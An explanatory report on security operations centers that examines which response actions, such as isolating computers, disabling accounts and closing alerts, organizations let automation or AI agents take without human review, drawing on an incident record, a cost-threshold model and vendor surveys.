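# Which Security Actions Organizations Let Automation Take Without Human Review

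## Security actions, human review and classes of risk

A security operations center (SOC) is the team, in-house or hired, that watches an organization's computers, accounts and networks for attacks and responds to them. Its work starts with alerts, which are messages from security tools that something may be an attack. Handling an alert involves small tasks such as looking up who owns the machine and checking whether an internet address has a bad reputation, then either closing the alert as harmless or taking action, such as deleting an email or locking an account. For years people did nearly all of this by hand, according to *SOC Automation*, a guide from the software vendor Splunk. Software can now do each of these tasks alone. Organizations let it do some of them before anyone has looked at the case, and hold others until a person approves.

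An unreviewed action is one that takes effect before anyone has judged that particular case. Whether an organization tolerates such an action depends a good deal on how much harm a mistake would do.

### One alert, from detection to recovery

At 03:42 on November 10, 2021, an attacker used a user name with no password to break into a database server at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications (NCSA), a research computing center at the University of Illinois. In *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, Yang, Chen and colleagues reconstructed what followed from the center's alert log and incident report. The break-in set off no alert. Two minutes later, the attacker downloaded three files and used the server to probe 250 outside machines within five seconds. The probing triggered the first alert, from Zeek, a program that monitors network traffic.

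Alerts like this one go to a security information and event management (SIEM) system, which gathers events from many tools in one place. The next step is usually enrichment, which means adding facts to the alert, such as who owns the machine, what runs on it, and whether the remote address is known to be malicious. *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cyber Risk Management* (2025), a guide from the US standards agency NIST, recommends using asset inventories and current threat intelligence at this step. A person or program then judges whether the alert is real.

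The attacker was also probing at least 35 machines inside the center. A black hole router, which discards traffic from addresses on a blocklist, stopped the probing automatically, without human approval. But the captured server stayed online for three hours and 27 minutes after the first alert. It attempted 1,069 logins on outside web servers and guessed passwords over 5,164 connections before an analyst noticed at 07:11 and cut off all access to and from it.

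Cutting off the server was containment, which means stopping an attack from spreading. In NIST's sequence, the next steps are eradication (removing the attacker's files and closing the hole) and recovery (returning systems to normal from clean backups, with new passwords and patches). At NCSA, outside vendors confirmed around 08:10 that one of the downloaded files was malicious, and by 18:00 the team had blocked outside access to the database software on certain servers. Investigators did not get the copy of the captured server they needed until December 23. Such delays are ordinary at NCSA, where the average investigation after an attack took 53 days.

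Other tools can contain a machine much sooner. Endpoint detection and response (EDR) software runs on each computer, where it records activity, detects attacks and can stop programs or cut the computer off the network. Security orchestration, automation and response (SOAR) software runs prewritten procedures, called playbooks, across several tools at once. In a case Microsoft published in August 2026, its Defender product raised an alert on a computer at QNET, a direct-selling company, at 09:23:20 and had isolated the machine by 09:25:28, with no action from QNET's staff. Microsoft chose the example to promote the feature, so a response time of 128 seconds may not be typical.

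### What happens when an action is wrong

Security teams mostly use eight actions day to day. These differ more in the consequences of a mistake than in how hard they are to carry out.

| Action | If it is wrong | Who notices, and when | How to undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enrichment | A false fact misleads the next judgment | Often nobody | Correct the fact and judge again |
| Closing an alert | A real attack continues | Possibly nobody, until the attacker does visible damage | Reopen the alert; the damage remains |
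| Deleting a message | A genuine order or invoice vanishes | The recipient, perhaps days later | Restore a retained copy, or ask the sender for another |
| Quarantining a file | A program stops working | Its users, within minutes if they rely on it | Release the file |
| Blocking an address | A website, partner or customer becomes unreachable | Staff soon; outsiders may give up without complaining | Remove the block |
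| Isolating a computer | Its user, or everyone who depends on it, loses the connection | Almost at once if it is in use | Release it remotely, or by hand if that fails |
| Revoking a session | A person must sign in again; an unattended process may stop | When the current access pass expires | Sign in again |
| Disabling an account | Its owner loses everything behind that sign-in | At the next attempt to use it | Enable the account |

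A list of response actions from Sophos, a security company, is a rough guide to which actions can be reversed. Most are listed with their opposites: isolate and un-isolate, block and unblock, disable and enable. Deleting a file, ending a process and revoking a session have no listed opposite. Revoking a session is still mild for most people, who just enter their password again, so the lack of an opposite is little indication of harm by itself.

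Similar-sounding actions can also differ in how permanent they are. MITRE, a US nonprofit research organization, keeps a catalog of defensive techniques. Its *Evict* page defines account locking as temporarily disabling an account, and credential revocation as permanently deleting a set of credentials. In MITRE's *Restore Access*, staff unlock a locked account and issue a new credential after a revocation.

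Undoing an action may also take longer than doing it. Microsoft's *Explain device actions* describes an isolated computer as normally keeping one connection, to the security service. Staff use that connection to release the computer. If it fails, Red Canary's *Defender for Endpoint Agent Stuck in Isolation* offers a script that works on that one machine only. Someone has to take the script to the computer and run it there as an administrator. If the computer is a laptop in a hotel room, its owner could lose the day.

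Revoking a session cuts off access only after a delay. After sign-in, a Microsoft 365 user holds a short-lived access token, which opens the application, and a refresh token, which fetches the next access token. *Revoke Microsoft 365 Refresh Tokens* (2025), from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, explains that administrators can revoke the refresh token but must let the access token expire, by default after an hour. An attacker may therefore keep access until the token expires, and an employee targeted by mistake may not notice the revocation until then.

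The mistakes that matter most for the rest of this subject are the ones nobody reports. People call when their machine is wrongly isolated, but nobody complains about a false dismissal, in which a person or software closes the alert for a real attack as harmless, and the team's records show one more alert dealt with. An organization can therefore learn from complaints that its software isolates too many machines, but it has to check for itself whether the software closes too many alerts. A related failure went unnoticed at NCSA. The attacker's address had scanned the center on five separate days about a month before the break-in, had contacted the later victim, and had raised five alerts that led to nothing.

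### Where the person stands

An organization can choose among four levels of human review for an automated action. With prior approval, software proposes the action and somebody must agree before it runs. With a veto period, the software announces the action and carries it out after a set time unless somebody objects. With later review, the software acts first and a person checks all or some of the actions afterwards. With no review, nobody checks the actions unless something breaks.

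Microsoft's Defender lets organizations choose whether staff approve actions beforehand or review them afterward. According to Microsoft's *Review remediation actions following an automated investigation*, under "full" automation the software removes what it has found to be malicious and the staff's task is to review completed actions, while under a "semi" setting that requires approval for any remediation, the same actions wait for approval. Staff can undo a completed action, according to Microsoft's *Manage automated investigations*. But if a team never reviews completed actions, those actions get no human review, even though the setting is the same.

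A veto period is just as fragile, because if the warning arrives overnight and nobody reads it, the action runs unreviewed. Only prior approval guarantees that a person sees the case first, and even that doesn't guarantee they think carefully before clicking to approve.

In managed detection and response (MDR), an outside company monitors a customer's systems and, if permitted, acts on them. Sophos' *MDR threat response* describes two modes. In "Collaborate" mode, the Sophos team needs written authorization before it acts. In "Authorize" mode, it contains threats on its own and tells the customer afterwards. A customer in Collaborate mode can also tick a box that switches Sophos to Authorize mode if none of the customer's contacts acknowledges its calls.

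Authorize mode is a standing authorization, meaning permission given in advance for a whole class of actions, so that no case needs its own approval. If Sophos isolates a computer under this mode, a manager at the customer may have approved such actions months earlier, knowing nothing about that computer. An analyst at Sophos may also have decided to isolate it during the attack, knowing a great deal about the attack and perhaps little about what the computer is for. A standing authorization can also cover actions taken by software. NIST suggests that organizations consider authorizing their internet providers to act automatically against certain incidents, such as large floods of junk traffic. A person approves that arrangement in advance, but nobody reviews each flood before the provider acts. A human made a decision in all of these cases, so judging how much human review an action received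 requires knowing who decided, when, and with what information.

Whether an action is automated, whether it uses AI and whether a person reviews it are also separate questions. NCSA's router automatically blocks addresses that match fixed, high-confidence patterns, without human review or any need for AI. A playbook that collects evidence but waits for an analyst's consent before disabling an account, as Splunk recommends, combines automation with human review. If a language model writes the recommendation that the analyst reads, the process uses AI, but a person still judges the case.

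The term "human in the loop" has more than one meaning. *Cybersecurity AI* (Mayoral-Vilches, 2025) counts a human as in the loop if a person reviews the action later or holds a veto at some point. This definition suits grading a machine's independence, which is the purpose of the paper's six-level scale and of other published scales. It is less useful to someone whose computer was taken offline before anyone reviewed the action.

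### The same command, a different risk

The eight actions can't be sorted into safe and dangerous by name, because the risk also depends on what each action is applied to. The commands to isolate a laptop and a payment server differ only in the machine name, but isolating the laptop leaves its owner without email for an afternoon, while isolating the server stops a business from taking payments.

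A risk class is a group of security actions ranked by the harm a wrong one would do. Each action has to be classified together with its target, using three properties: reach, or how many people, machines or services the action affects; reversibility, including how long the undoing takes; and the importance of the asset. NIST's factors for deciding how to respond to an incident overlap with these and include asset criticality and recoverability. NIST also notes that an organization's leadership may reserve high-impact decisions for itself, such as shutting down a critical service.

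*Automated Response Playbook Criteria*, a sample rulebook for AI agents and SOAR software, sets conditions that a program can check. Software may isolate a computer without human review after, for example, a confirmed ransomware alert in which Google's threat intelligence service shows more than ten "malicious" ratings for the file. If the inventory tags the computer as "Production" or "High Value Asset", an analyst must approve the isolation first. The software must not isolate any machine on a list of essential systems, such as the domain controllers that handle an organization's sign-ins. Similar rules apply to accounts, where actions on administrators' accounts need approval, and to addresses that belong to critical services.

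These risk classes depend on an accurate asset inventory. If nobody has tagged a payment server, automation treats it like a laptop. Accounts can be misclassified in the same way. *Automated Remediation in the SOC* (Kohgadai, 2026) points out that revoking a session seems low-risk, but some sessions belong to programs that feed a production system, and ending one of those causes an outage. Kohgadai works for a company that sells automated investigation, but that commercial interest has little bearing on this point.

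### When acting first is worth it

A simple calculation shows how the harm of a mistake should affect which actions need human review. Let p be the chance that the alert is a real attack, D the extra loss from waiting for a review if it is real, and C the loss from acting on harmless activity. Assume for now that the reviewer is always right, although human reviewers do make mistakes.

Acting at once costs nothing extra if the attack is real and C if it is not, so the expected loss is (1 − p)C. Waiting costs D if the attack is real and nothing if it is not, so the expected loss is pD. Acting at once is better when

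pD > (1 − p)C, which rearranges to p > C/(C + D).

Two invented examples show how the threshold for acting depends on the costs. Suppose wrongly isolating a laptop costs $500 in lost work, and waiting during a real attack costs $20,000. The software should isolate the laptop if the chance that the alert is real exceeds 500/20,500, or about 2.4%, so it should act even if 97 of every 100 such alerts are false. For a payment server, suppose wrongful isolation costs $200,000 in lost sales and waiting costs $300,000. The threshold is then 200,000/500,000, or 40%. If an alert has a 10% chance of being real, isolating the laptop has an expected loss of $450, compared with $2,000 for waiting, so the software should isolate it. Isolating the server has an expected loss of $180,000, compared with $30,000 for waiting, so the software should wait, even though the evidence is equally good.

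Delay in acting on the server does 15 times as much harm as delay in the other example, but the server still has the higher threshold because only the ratio of C to D matters. "This system is too important to leave undefended" and "this system is too important to switch off by mistake" are both sound arguments, and deciding between them requires estimates of both C and D.

D also depends on how soon a reviewer is available. At NCSA, more attacks began outside working hours than within them, but discoveries peaked between 8 and 10 in the morning. For the same alert on the same machine, a team could sensibly require approval at noon and let the software act on its own at midnight. C shrinks if mistakes end early, and Microsoft's isolation feature includes an automatic release for this purpose.

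The calculation should also include the reviewer's time. If one review costs R, waiting costs pD + R, and the threshold drops to (C − R)/(C + D). When a mistake would cost less than the review, the software should act without one, whatever p is. Most enrichment falls into this category. The rule reverses for closing an alert, because the costly mistake is dismissing a real attack. If F is the loss from that mistake, closing the alert without review makes sense only when pF is less than R, and F can be very large.

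In practice hardly anyone knows these numbers. *Survivor* (2019), a system that chooses responses to intrusions by how much they would reduce availability, uses labels such as "low" and "high" instead of monetary amounts because exact figures would need accurate asset values and records of past intrusions, which its designers assume are missing. The rule also treats alerts one at a time. If a faulty detection rule flags the same harmless file as malicious on ten thousand laptops in one morning, the cost is higher than that of ten thousand separate $500 mistakes, because the help desk is overwhelmed and the business stops.

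In *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, Canale (2026) simulated a company network with 73 attacks over two days. A policy of human review for every alert contained 32 attacks, with a median time of 28.7 minutes, and needed 76 reviews a day. A policy that let a language model isolate machines and accounts and close alerts cut the median time to 8.9 minutes and the reviews to six a day, but contained only 17 attacks. Two of its 16 daily containment actions hit harmless activity, so about seven in eight were right, which would exceed even the payment server's 40% threshold. Much of the damage came from closing alerts on real attacks. Canale concludes that automatic response suits a narrow set of high-confidence actions with little reach.

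### Why p is often lower than it looks

If attacks are rare, a tool that flags only 1% of harmless events may be right in only about 1% of its alerts. *Living-off-the-Land Abuse Detection Using Natural Language Processing and Supervised Learning* (2022) illustrates this with a medical example from the security researcher Stefan Axelsson, in which a disease affects one person in 10,000 and a test for it has a 1% false-positive rate. Among 10,000 people, a test that never misses a case would flag the one person who is ill and about 100 who are well. A person who tests positive therefore has about a 1 in 101 chance of being ill.

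In general, if r is the share of events that are attacks, s the share of attacks the tool catches and f the share of harmless events it flags, then

p = rs / (rs + (1 − r)f).

When r is tiny, f matters most. In the example of the two invented machines, suppose there is one attack per 10,000 events and the tool misses none. To isolate the laptop without review, the tool must flag fewer than about 0.4% of harmless events. For the payment server, the limit is about 0.015%. *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) put the false-alarm rate of most machine-learning intrusion detectors at the time at around 1%, with rare exceptions near 0.1%. At that base rate, most detectors would not qualify for either machine, and the exceptions would qualify only for the laptop.

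NCSA's own figures are starker. Between December 2020 and July 2022, its network monitor raised 14.4 million alerts. Yang and colleagues could tie 1,114 of them, about one in 13,000, to successful attacks. About 49% were benign triggers, meaning the alert fired correctly but the activity had a legitimate explanation. Isolating a machine because of one average alert would have been unjustified. But the captured server set off 1,100 alerts in under four hours, compared with 0.14 for a typical machine, and p would have been much higher for a rule that waited for such a surge.

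Blocking outside addresses based on the same alerts carries a different risk, because the decision depends only on whether the address is hostile. The router acted on 6.5 million alerts, 44.9% of the total, and about 61% of those came from real attempts to attack. The other 39% or so were benign triggers, such as scans by security vendors. The most persistent "attacker", active on 573 days, was a scanner that a member of the security team had set up to test the router. Dropping its traffic did almost no harm, and a team of nine could not have reviewed 11,000 blocks a day.

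## What surveys say about which actions are delegated

No survey from 2025 or 2026 seems to show, for each of the eight actions, whether software may act before anyone has looked at the case, which machines or accounts it may act on, and whether a person checks afterwards. Security companies have published many surveys about AI in the SOC, and two come close by measuring how far teams let AI act alone. The others mostly measure whether teams use AI for a task, trust it, or want it.

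### Darktrace's 14%

The larger of the two surveys comes from Darktrace, a British company that sells AI software for detecting and responding to attacks. *The State of AI Cybersecurity 2026* (2026) reports online responses from 1,540 security leaders and practitioners in 14 countries, collected in October and November 2025. One question was headed "Level of AI autonomy in your SOC today". The table gives the answers for all respondents and for four roles, including chief information security officers (CISOs).

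| Level of autonomy | Everyone | CISOs | IT managers | Security architects | Threat analysts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High: AI can act independently, including some remediation | 14% | 18% | 15% | 9% | 9% |
| Medium: AI can act with human approval | 70% | 75% | 71% | 61% | 58% |
| Low: AI only recommends | 13% | 5% | 12% | 25% | 27% |
| None: AI plays no role in decisions | 2% | 2% | 2% | 3% | 2% |
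| Not sure | 1% | 0% | 1% | 3% | 4% |

The 14% is the share of SOCs in which AI does at least something alone, and it doesn't show which actions those are. Respondents had to choose one level for their whole SOC. A team that lets software isolate laptops but requires approval for servers fits both "High" and "Medium", so some of the 70% may let AI act alone on small things. A team that lets AI act at night and reviews every action in the morning could also have chosen "High", although Darktrace describes the 14% as having no human in the loop.

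In the same survey, 67% said they use agentic AI, which chooses and carries out its own steps towards a goal, but most of them evidently require approval before it acts. About 74% said they are limiting AI's autonomy until its outputs become easier to explain, although 89% said they already have good visibility into its reasoning. Those two answers are hard to reconcile unless people want more than "good visibility" before they let software disconnect a machine.

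### Why executives report more autonomy

In Darktrace's survey, executives reported AI acting independently twice as often as analysts did, a gap of nine points. The sample had roughly 450 executives and 120 analysts, operators and incident responders, so chance alone would rarely produce a gap that large. Darktrace suggests that leaders believe their organizations have deployed the most advanced technology, while practitioners are more realistic. SANS (2026), a security training organization, also found that executives and practitioners reached different conclusions about the same organization. The security company Exabeam found a similar gap in trust, with 29% of teams but only 10% of analysts trusting AI to act on its own, according to Digitalisation World's *Exabeam research uncovers AI disconnect between security leaders and practitioners*.

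Overconfidence may be part of the answer, but the biggest disagreement in Darktrace's table is over whether AI only recommends actions. Only 5% of CISOs said this, compared with 27% of analysts. Some of the gap could come from how the two groups use words. If software suggests isolating a machine and an analyst clicks the button, the CISO may call that AI acting with approval, while the analyst may see it as a person acting on a suggestion.

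Executives may also know about actions that analysts never see. A CISO who signed a standing authorization with an MDR provider knows that the provider can isolate machines overnight, but an in-house analyst might only see a closed case the next day. In Darktrace's 2025 survey, 60% of CISOs said they knew exactly which types of AI their tools used, compared with 10% of analysts and operators, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *CISOs report increase in AI-powered cyber threats impacting their organizations*. CISOs could again be overconfident, or they could know more because they read the contracts.

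The executives and analysts may also work for different companies with different rules. Settling the question would require answers from both groups at the same company and a log of what the software did there. Analysts are probably more reliable about actions they handle themselves, so 9% is about as defensible as 14%, but the 9% figure rests on only about 11 people.

### Low-risk and medium-risk actions

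Prophet Security, which sells software that investigates alerts, has published the only breakdown by risk. Kohgadai (2026), in *State of AI in the SOC 2026*, gives the results of its survey of 250 security leaders and practitioners, which a firm called ViB carried out. On autonomy, the answers were:

| What AI may do | Share |
|---|---|
| Read-only triage | 13% |
| Recommend actions that a human then executes | 44% |
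| Execute low-risk actions automatically | 30% |
| Execute medium-risk actions automatically as well | 13% |
| Act with full autonomy, unsupervised | 0% |

The shares add up to 100%, so 43% let AI carry out at least low-risk actions on its own, three times Darktrace's figure. One reason may be that Prophet's survey offered a low-risk option, so teams that automate only small things didn't have to describe their whole SOC as highly autonomous. Prophet also published its results about nine months after Darktrace's fieldwork.

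Different denominators may also explain most of the gap between Kohgadai's 43% and Darktrace's 14%. Kohgadai does not state whether the autonomy figures cover all 250 respondents or only the 40% who run AI in their SOC. If they cover only AI users, 43% of that group is about 17% of the whole sample, which is close to Darktrace's figure.

The share falls from 43% for low-risk actions to 13% for medium-risk ones, as the cost calculation would predict. But respondents could not choose medium-risk automation without also choosing low-risk automation, so the second share could not have exceeded the first. The size of the drop is more informative, because it shows that about seven in ten of the teams that automate anything stop at low-risk actions. The survey also offered no option for high-risk actions between medium risk and full autonomy.

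The published results don't define "low-risk" either. One team might use the term for looking up an address, while another might use it for revoking a session. Kohgadai's warning about sessions that feed production systems shows how easily a team could misclassify an action.

Prophet also asked how teams check AI's verdicts, and 57% of respondents said a human must review every verdict before the alert closes. So at most 43% let AI close some alerts without prior review, and the true share is probably lower because some of those teams may not let AI close alerts at all. About 40% have senior analysts check a sample of verdicts afterward, and 5% have no formal process. These groups overlap because respondents could evidently give several answers.

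When automation doesn't close an alert, a person may not review it either. Prophet's respondents leave an average of 28% of their alerts uninvestigated, and 60% said that an alert they had ignored or never investigated later turned out to signal a risk to customer data or a risk of downtime or business disruption. If an attack is real, leaving its alert unopened has the same effect as wrongly dismissing it. A fair test of automated closing would compare its mistakes with those of the existing process, including attacks missed because nobody opened the alert.

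### Using AI for containment

Tines, which sells workflow automation software, surveyed 70 security leaders and practitioners for its Security Hype Check. It published the results in a sponsored Cybersecurity Dive article, *AI-assisted detection is easy to trust. AI-led containment isn’t* (November 2026). Of the respondents, 64% use AI to detect threats or anomalies and 26% use it for containment, such as isolating a host or disabling an account.

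The 26% is about 18 of the 70 respondents. Even if the 70 were a random sample, the true share could be between about 16% and 36%. The gap between detection and containment is still too wide for chance to explain. Tines cautions that the findings describe the respondents, not the industry.

A team can use AI for containment and still require human approval. The category includes both an analyst who asks a language model which machines to isolate and then isolates them by hand, and a team whose software isolates machines without human review. Only 9% of respondents, about six people, described their AI as heavily integrated, with autonomy to act on some decisions. Even this description combines how much a team uses AI with whether the AI can act alone. A team that uses AI very little but lets it block addresses unsupervised would have no obvious reason to choose that answer.

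Flashpoint, a threat intelligence company, asked security teams a similar question about AI agents. In *Defenders Reluctant to Deploy Agentic AI as a Cybersecurity Tool*, Palmer (2026) reports that 25% of the teams actively use agents in defense and 20% are running a closed pilot. The agents' tasks range from retrieving information and prioritizing alerts to blocking IP addresses and updating blacklists, but Palmer gives no share for any of them. Some organizations let agents take actions that directly affect operations, but many are wary of doing so. One respondent told Flashpoint, "An agent that's confidently wrong is worse than one that's slow." Of the two invented examples in the previous section, this applies to the payment server but not the laptop.

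The closest figure for investigation comes from a survey by Dropzone AI, which sells software that investigates alerts. *Security leaders are embracing AI in the SOC* (Kelly, 2026) reports that 39% of respondents use AI for autonomous investigations. An investigation mostly consists of collecting and judging facts, so it disrupts nobody while it runs. The risk comes at the end, when the software may either hand its verdict to a person or close the alert. The 39% figure doesn't show how many respondents let the software close alerts.

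Dropzone AI also found that 55% of alerts are never investigated or validated, about twice Prophet's 28%. The two companies sell similar products and published their results three months apart. Given that gap, a ten-point difference between two surveys on something as vague as autonomy means little.

### Which tasks people think suit AI agents

*The Agentic SOC* (DeMattia and Gruber, 2026), published in February, has the longest breakdown by task, but it measures opinion. Google commissioned the research firm Omdia to survey 300 security practitioners and SOC managers in North America. Respondents chose up to five tasks that they "believe are most suitable for AI agents in security operations".

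| Task | Share choosing it |
|---|---|
| Threat intelligence analysis | 36% |
| Security orchestration | 32% |
| Automated incident response | 29% |
| Threat investigation | 28% |
| Security posture assessment | 27% |
| Detection engineering | 26% |
| Malware analysis | 26% |
| Threat hunting | 24% |
| Vulnerability management | 24% |
| Penetration testing | 23% |
| Alert triage and prioritization | 22% |
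| Phishing detection | 22% |
| Periodic reports and dashboards | 21% |
| User behavior analytics | 20% |

Automated incident response ranks eight percentage points above writing reports, even though it is far more likely to take a business offline, so respondents do not seem to have had harm in mind. They were presumably choosing the tasks where they most wanted help, and some may have skipped triage because they already automate it with other tools. The shares also vary fairly little between tasks. Respondents chose 3.6 tasks each on average, so random picks would have given every task about 26%, and with 300 people most of the shares are within sampling error of that.

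Darktrace's survey shows a similar reversal. When respondents named the areas where AI has the greatest impact, 48% chose automated response and containment, 39% chose threat intelligence enrichment, and 37% chose alert triage. Yet only 14% of the same sample let AI take remediation actions independently. Unlike looking up an address, isolating a machine stops an attack, so it makes sense that people find containment more valuable and still require human approval for it.

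### Wanting oversight and having rules

Cyware, a threat intelligence company, surveyed more than 100 security professionals at RSAC 2026, a large security conference. Sprogis reports in *Cybersecurity Teams Want AI Tools, But Human Oversight Rules Are Lagging* that 77% want AI tools that involve human oversight, while 32% have clear rules for using them. At least 45% of respondents therefore want such tools but have no clear rules. Sprogis points out that a rule against AI making "major" decisions on its own doesn't settle whether blocking an address is major. Unless the organization defines the term, the answer may depend on the product's default settings or whoever is on shift.

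Another survey, Tines' *Voice of Security 2026* (2026), suggests that many security professionals don't know how well their organization's checks work. Sapio Research surveyed 1,813 of them for the report, half leaders and half practitioners. Only 45% were "very confident" that AI's outputs go through human checks or other guardrails before anyone uses them in security decisions or actions. The share was 65% in the half of organizations with an active formal AI policy, which implies about 25% in the rest. A policy may well improve the checks, but it may also just make people more confident that somebody is doing them. "Other guardrails" could include a purely automatic limit, so a "very confident" answer doesn't establish that a person reviews anything.

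According to Mitra's *Building a Trusted Autonomous SOC Beyond Human Scale*, 84% of organizations describe their operations as AI-assisted or AI-augmented rather than fully autonomous. The figure comes from Splunk's *The Dream Is Real*, for which Omdia surveyed 400 IT and security professionals. It is too broad to compare with the 70% of Darktrace's respondents who specifically said that AI needs approval to act, because a SOC could let software isolate laptops without approval and still call itself AI-assisted if analysts handled everything else.

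### The figures by action

The table below lists the survey results for the eight actions and for investigation, followed by results for the broader classes that some surveys used. The middle column holds only figures about AI working without prior approval. An empty cell means that none of these surveys includes a figure.

| Action class | Share letting AI do it without prior approval | Nearest other figure |
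|---|---|---|
| Enrichment | | 26% automate the link between threat intelligence and operations (Sprogis) |
| Investigating an alert | 39%, with the final verdict possibly reviewed (Kelly) | 28% think it suits AI agents (DeMattia and Gruber) |
| Closing an alert | At most 43% (Kohgadai) | |
| Deleting a message | | 22% think phishing detection suits AI agents (DeMattia and Gruber) |
| Quarantining a file | | |
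| Blocking an address | | Some teams use AI agents for it, share not given (Palmer) |
| Isolating a computer | | 26% use AI for containment of any type (Cybersecurity Dive) |
| Revoking a session | | |
| Disabling an account | | The same 26% (Cybersecurity Dive) |
| Low-risk actions, undefined | 43% (Kohgadai) | |
| Medium-risk actions, undefined | 13% (Kohgadai) | |
| Some remediation actions, unnamed | 14% (Darktrace) | |
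| All actions | 0% (Kohgadai) | |

The middle column is empty for all eight actions except closing an alert. Surveys therefore don't show whether organizations are more willing to let software isolate a laptop or disable an account. They do indicate that a minority of teams let AI make changes without prior approval, and that most of those teams limit it to actions they consider low-risk.

### Sponsors, respondents and wording

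Companies that sell security products paid for nearly all of these surveys, and the results often suit what they sell. Dropzone AI sells automated investigation and found that most alerts go uninvestigated. Tines sells a mix of fixed rules, AI and human approval, and argues in its article that containment needs agreed conditions before software acts alone. This doesn't make the numbers false, and there is no simple way to correct for it, because the funding doesn't push them all in one direction. Vendors can use a high figure to suggest that customers' competitors already have the technology, or a low one to suggest that customers need a better product.

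The respondents may also be unrepresentative. People who stop to answer a survey at a conference or complete an online questionnaire about AI may be more interested in it than their colleagues. Tines gives its large survey a margin of error of 2.3 points, but that covers only random sampling error, not differences between people who respond and people who don't. Managers also tend to outnumber the staff who handle alerts. Only 8% of Darktrace's sample were operators, analysts or incident responders. In Rapid7's *AI Is Working in the SOC* (2026), based on another Omdia survey, 41% of the 500 respondents were chief security officers or CISOs and 3% were threat hunters or incident responders. Google's survey was more balanced, with 160 analysts and engineers among its 300 respondents.

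Small differences in wording can matter more than either of these. Splunk's Omdia survey found that 65% of organizations were using agentic AI in security operations, while Google's Omdia survey found that 31% had it in production. *CISOs cautious as agentic AI adoption in security lags* (Salivio, 2026) reports that only 6% of the 650 CISOs Splunk surveyed for a different report had fully deployed it. An organization can count as "using" agentic AI if one analyst is trying it out, but a team that relies on agents for one task every day does not count as having "fully deployed" it.

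Questions about trust produce low numbers for a similar reason. In Splunk's 2025 survey, 11% of respondents trusted AI completely for mission-critical tasks, according to Security MEA's *Only 11% Trust AI For Mission-Critical Tasks*. Few people would say they trust anything completely, and an organization can let a tool isolate a laptop without that much trust in it.

Illumio, a network security company, surveyed 1,100 IT and security decision-makers in 10 markets. Lagonsin (2026), in *Illumio warns AI authority is outpacing security controls*, reports that 70% of organizations now let AI make decisions that required human approval a year earlier. That is five times Darktrace's 14%, but the question covered AI across the whole company, so an organization that lets a chatbot approve refunds could be included.

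Most of these survey questions also leave out automation that doesn't use AI. Tines recommends AI agents for triaging and investigating alerts, but fixed, rule-based workflows for destructive tasks that need precise control, such as disabling user accounts. A company that followed this advice could lock hundreds of accounts automatically and still truthfully answer that its AI only recommends actions. The bias is worst for destructive actions, since organizations may prefer predictable rules where a mistake would do serious harm.

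ExtraHop, a network security company, counted detections instead of organizations. *Two-thirds of cyber threats still require manual resolution* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that 68% of threat detections still require manual intervention to resolve. The other 32% presumably includes detections handled by fixed rules as well as by AI, and the figure doesn't separate closing a harmless alert from isolating a server. The choice of unit makes a large difference. NCSA makes thousands of automatic blocks a day but would count as one organization in Darktrace's survey, and its answer based on those blocks would be "None" because its router doesn't need AI.

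## Closing alerts without a person: Sophos's managed service

Sophos has published figures for its MDR service that count cases instead of organizations, which avoids some of the problems with surveys. In May 2026, Sophos reported on a year of using AI agents in the service, which by then had 40,000 customers. AI closed 52% of cases without human intervention. In cases that AI had permission to resolve, a fully automated response came 89 seconds after the case was created.

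Montenegro noted in *Does Sophos' Agentic SOC Data Change the MDR Conversation?* (2026) that companies selling AI for security teams rarely publish results from live use. Sophos did, but it didn't report what the AI did in these cases. Its definitions would fit both a service that locks thousands of accounts and one that mostly closes harmless alerts.

### What counts as a closed case

Sophos' *Managed Detection and Response and Managed Detection and Response Plus*, the service's terms as of October 2026, defines a case as a record of "an investigation, query, or request", so a customer can open one by asking a question. The terms also define a narrower category, the investigation case, which starts from a detection or a threat hunt and seems relevant enough to security to need analysis. Sophos did not specify which definition it used for the 52% figure. If it used the broad one, some of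 the closed cases may have had nothing to do with an attack. An older help page, Sophos' *Cases, Threat Hunts, and Other Important Terms*, for example, lists a severity level for the initial check of a new customer's settings.

Most automated filtering happens before a case exists. Munshaw's *Where AI in the SOC is actually delivering* reports that Sophos generates more than 34 million detections a day. In *Unlocking MDR*, a Sophos webinar for resellers from around September 2025, a company vice president put the workload at 20,000 cases a month, and elsewhere at 1,000 investigations a day. That is roughly one case for every 34,000 to 51,000 detections. Many detections are routine records, such as somebody signing in, so discarding them is mostly harmless. But a real attack discarded with them never becomes a case, so the 52% doesn't include it.

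At 20,000 cases a month, AI would close about 10,400. Sophos had about 32,000 MDR customers at the time of the webinar, so the average customer would have a case about every seven weeks, and AI would close about four of those a year.

Closing a case doesn't always mean the activity was harmless either. Sophos's terms allow it to resolve an investigation case without a response if the activity is not malicious, if it does not warrant a response, or if the customer has not authorized Sophos to act. In the last situation, Sophos could close the case while the attacker is still in the customer's systems. Sophos has not disclosed whether the 52% includes such cases.

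"Response" is just as broad. The terms count isolating a computer, disabling a user and revoking a session as response actions, but also querying a machine and notifying the customer, so an automatic email would qualify. In the May announcement, the 89 seconds start when the case is created, but in *AI speed. Human judgment*, a Sophos sales brief, they start at the alert. Sophos aims to create a case within two minutes of receiving a detection, so a customer who counts from the alert might wait more than twice as long. Sophos doesn't say whether 89 seconds is a mean or a median.

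### Whether AI contained anything

Sophos hasn't published how many of the AI-closed cases involved containment, but its software contains some attacks by itself. In one example from the webinar, an attacker used a fake sign-in page to hijack an employee's Microsoft 365 session on August 13, 2025. Sophos detected the attack at 16:54, and a minute later its software disabled the employee's sign-in and revoked the session. The presenter said this removed the attacker immediately, although an access token the attacker already held could have worked for up to another hour. At 06:48 the next morning, the customer confirmed that it had reset the password, and a Sophos analyst re-enabled the account.

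The employee was locked out for nearly 14 hours. That was worth it to stop a real intruder, but after a false positive the employee would have lost an evening's work for no benefit. Because an analyst restored the account, the case probably would not count as one that AI closed from start to finish, so the 52% may leave out some of Sophos's automatic containment.

The presenter estimated that the service had carried out more than 1,500 automated actions in Microsoft 365 since introducing them earlier that year. At 20,000 cases a month, that is about 2% of cases, even if every action belonged to a different case. The estimate leaves out actions on computers, and automation may have grown since. Still, it suggests that AI closed most of its cases without locking anyone's account.

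*Sophos AI Agents*, a February 2026 Sophos article by Hovor, also suggests that automation dismisses some alerts without human review. A triage agent removes duplicate detections, recognizes penetration tests (mock attacks a company orders against itself) and assigns a severity, which determines whether an analyst needs to look. If the case goes forward, an investigation agent plans its queries, runs them, revises the plan as evidence comes in, and writes a verdict with recommended actions. Analysts then confirm the findings and act.

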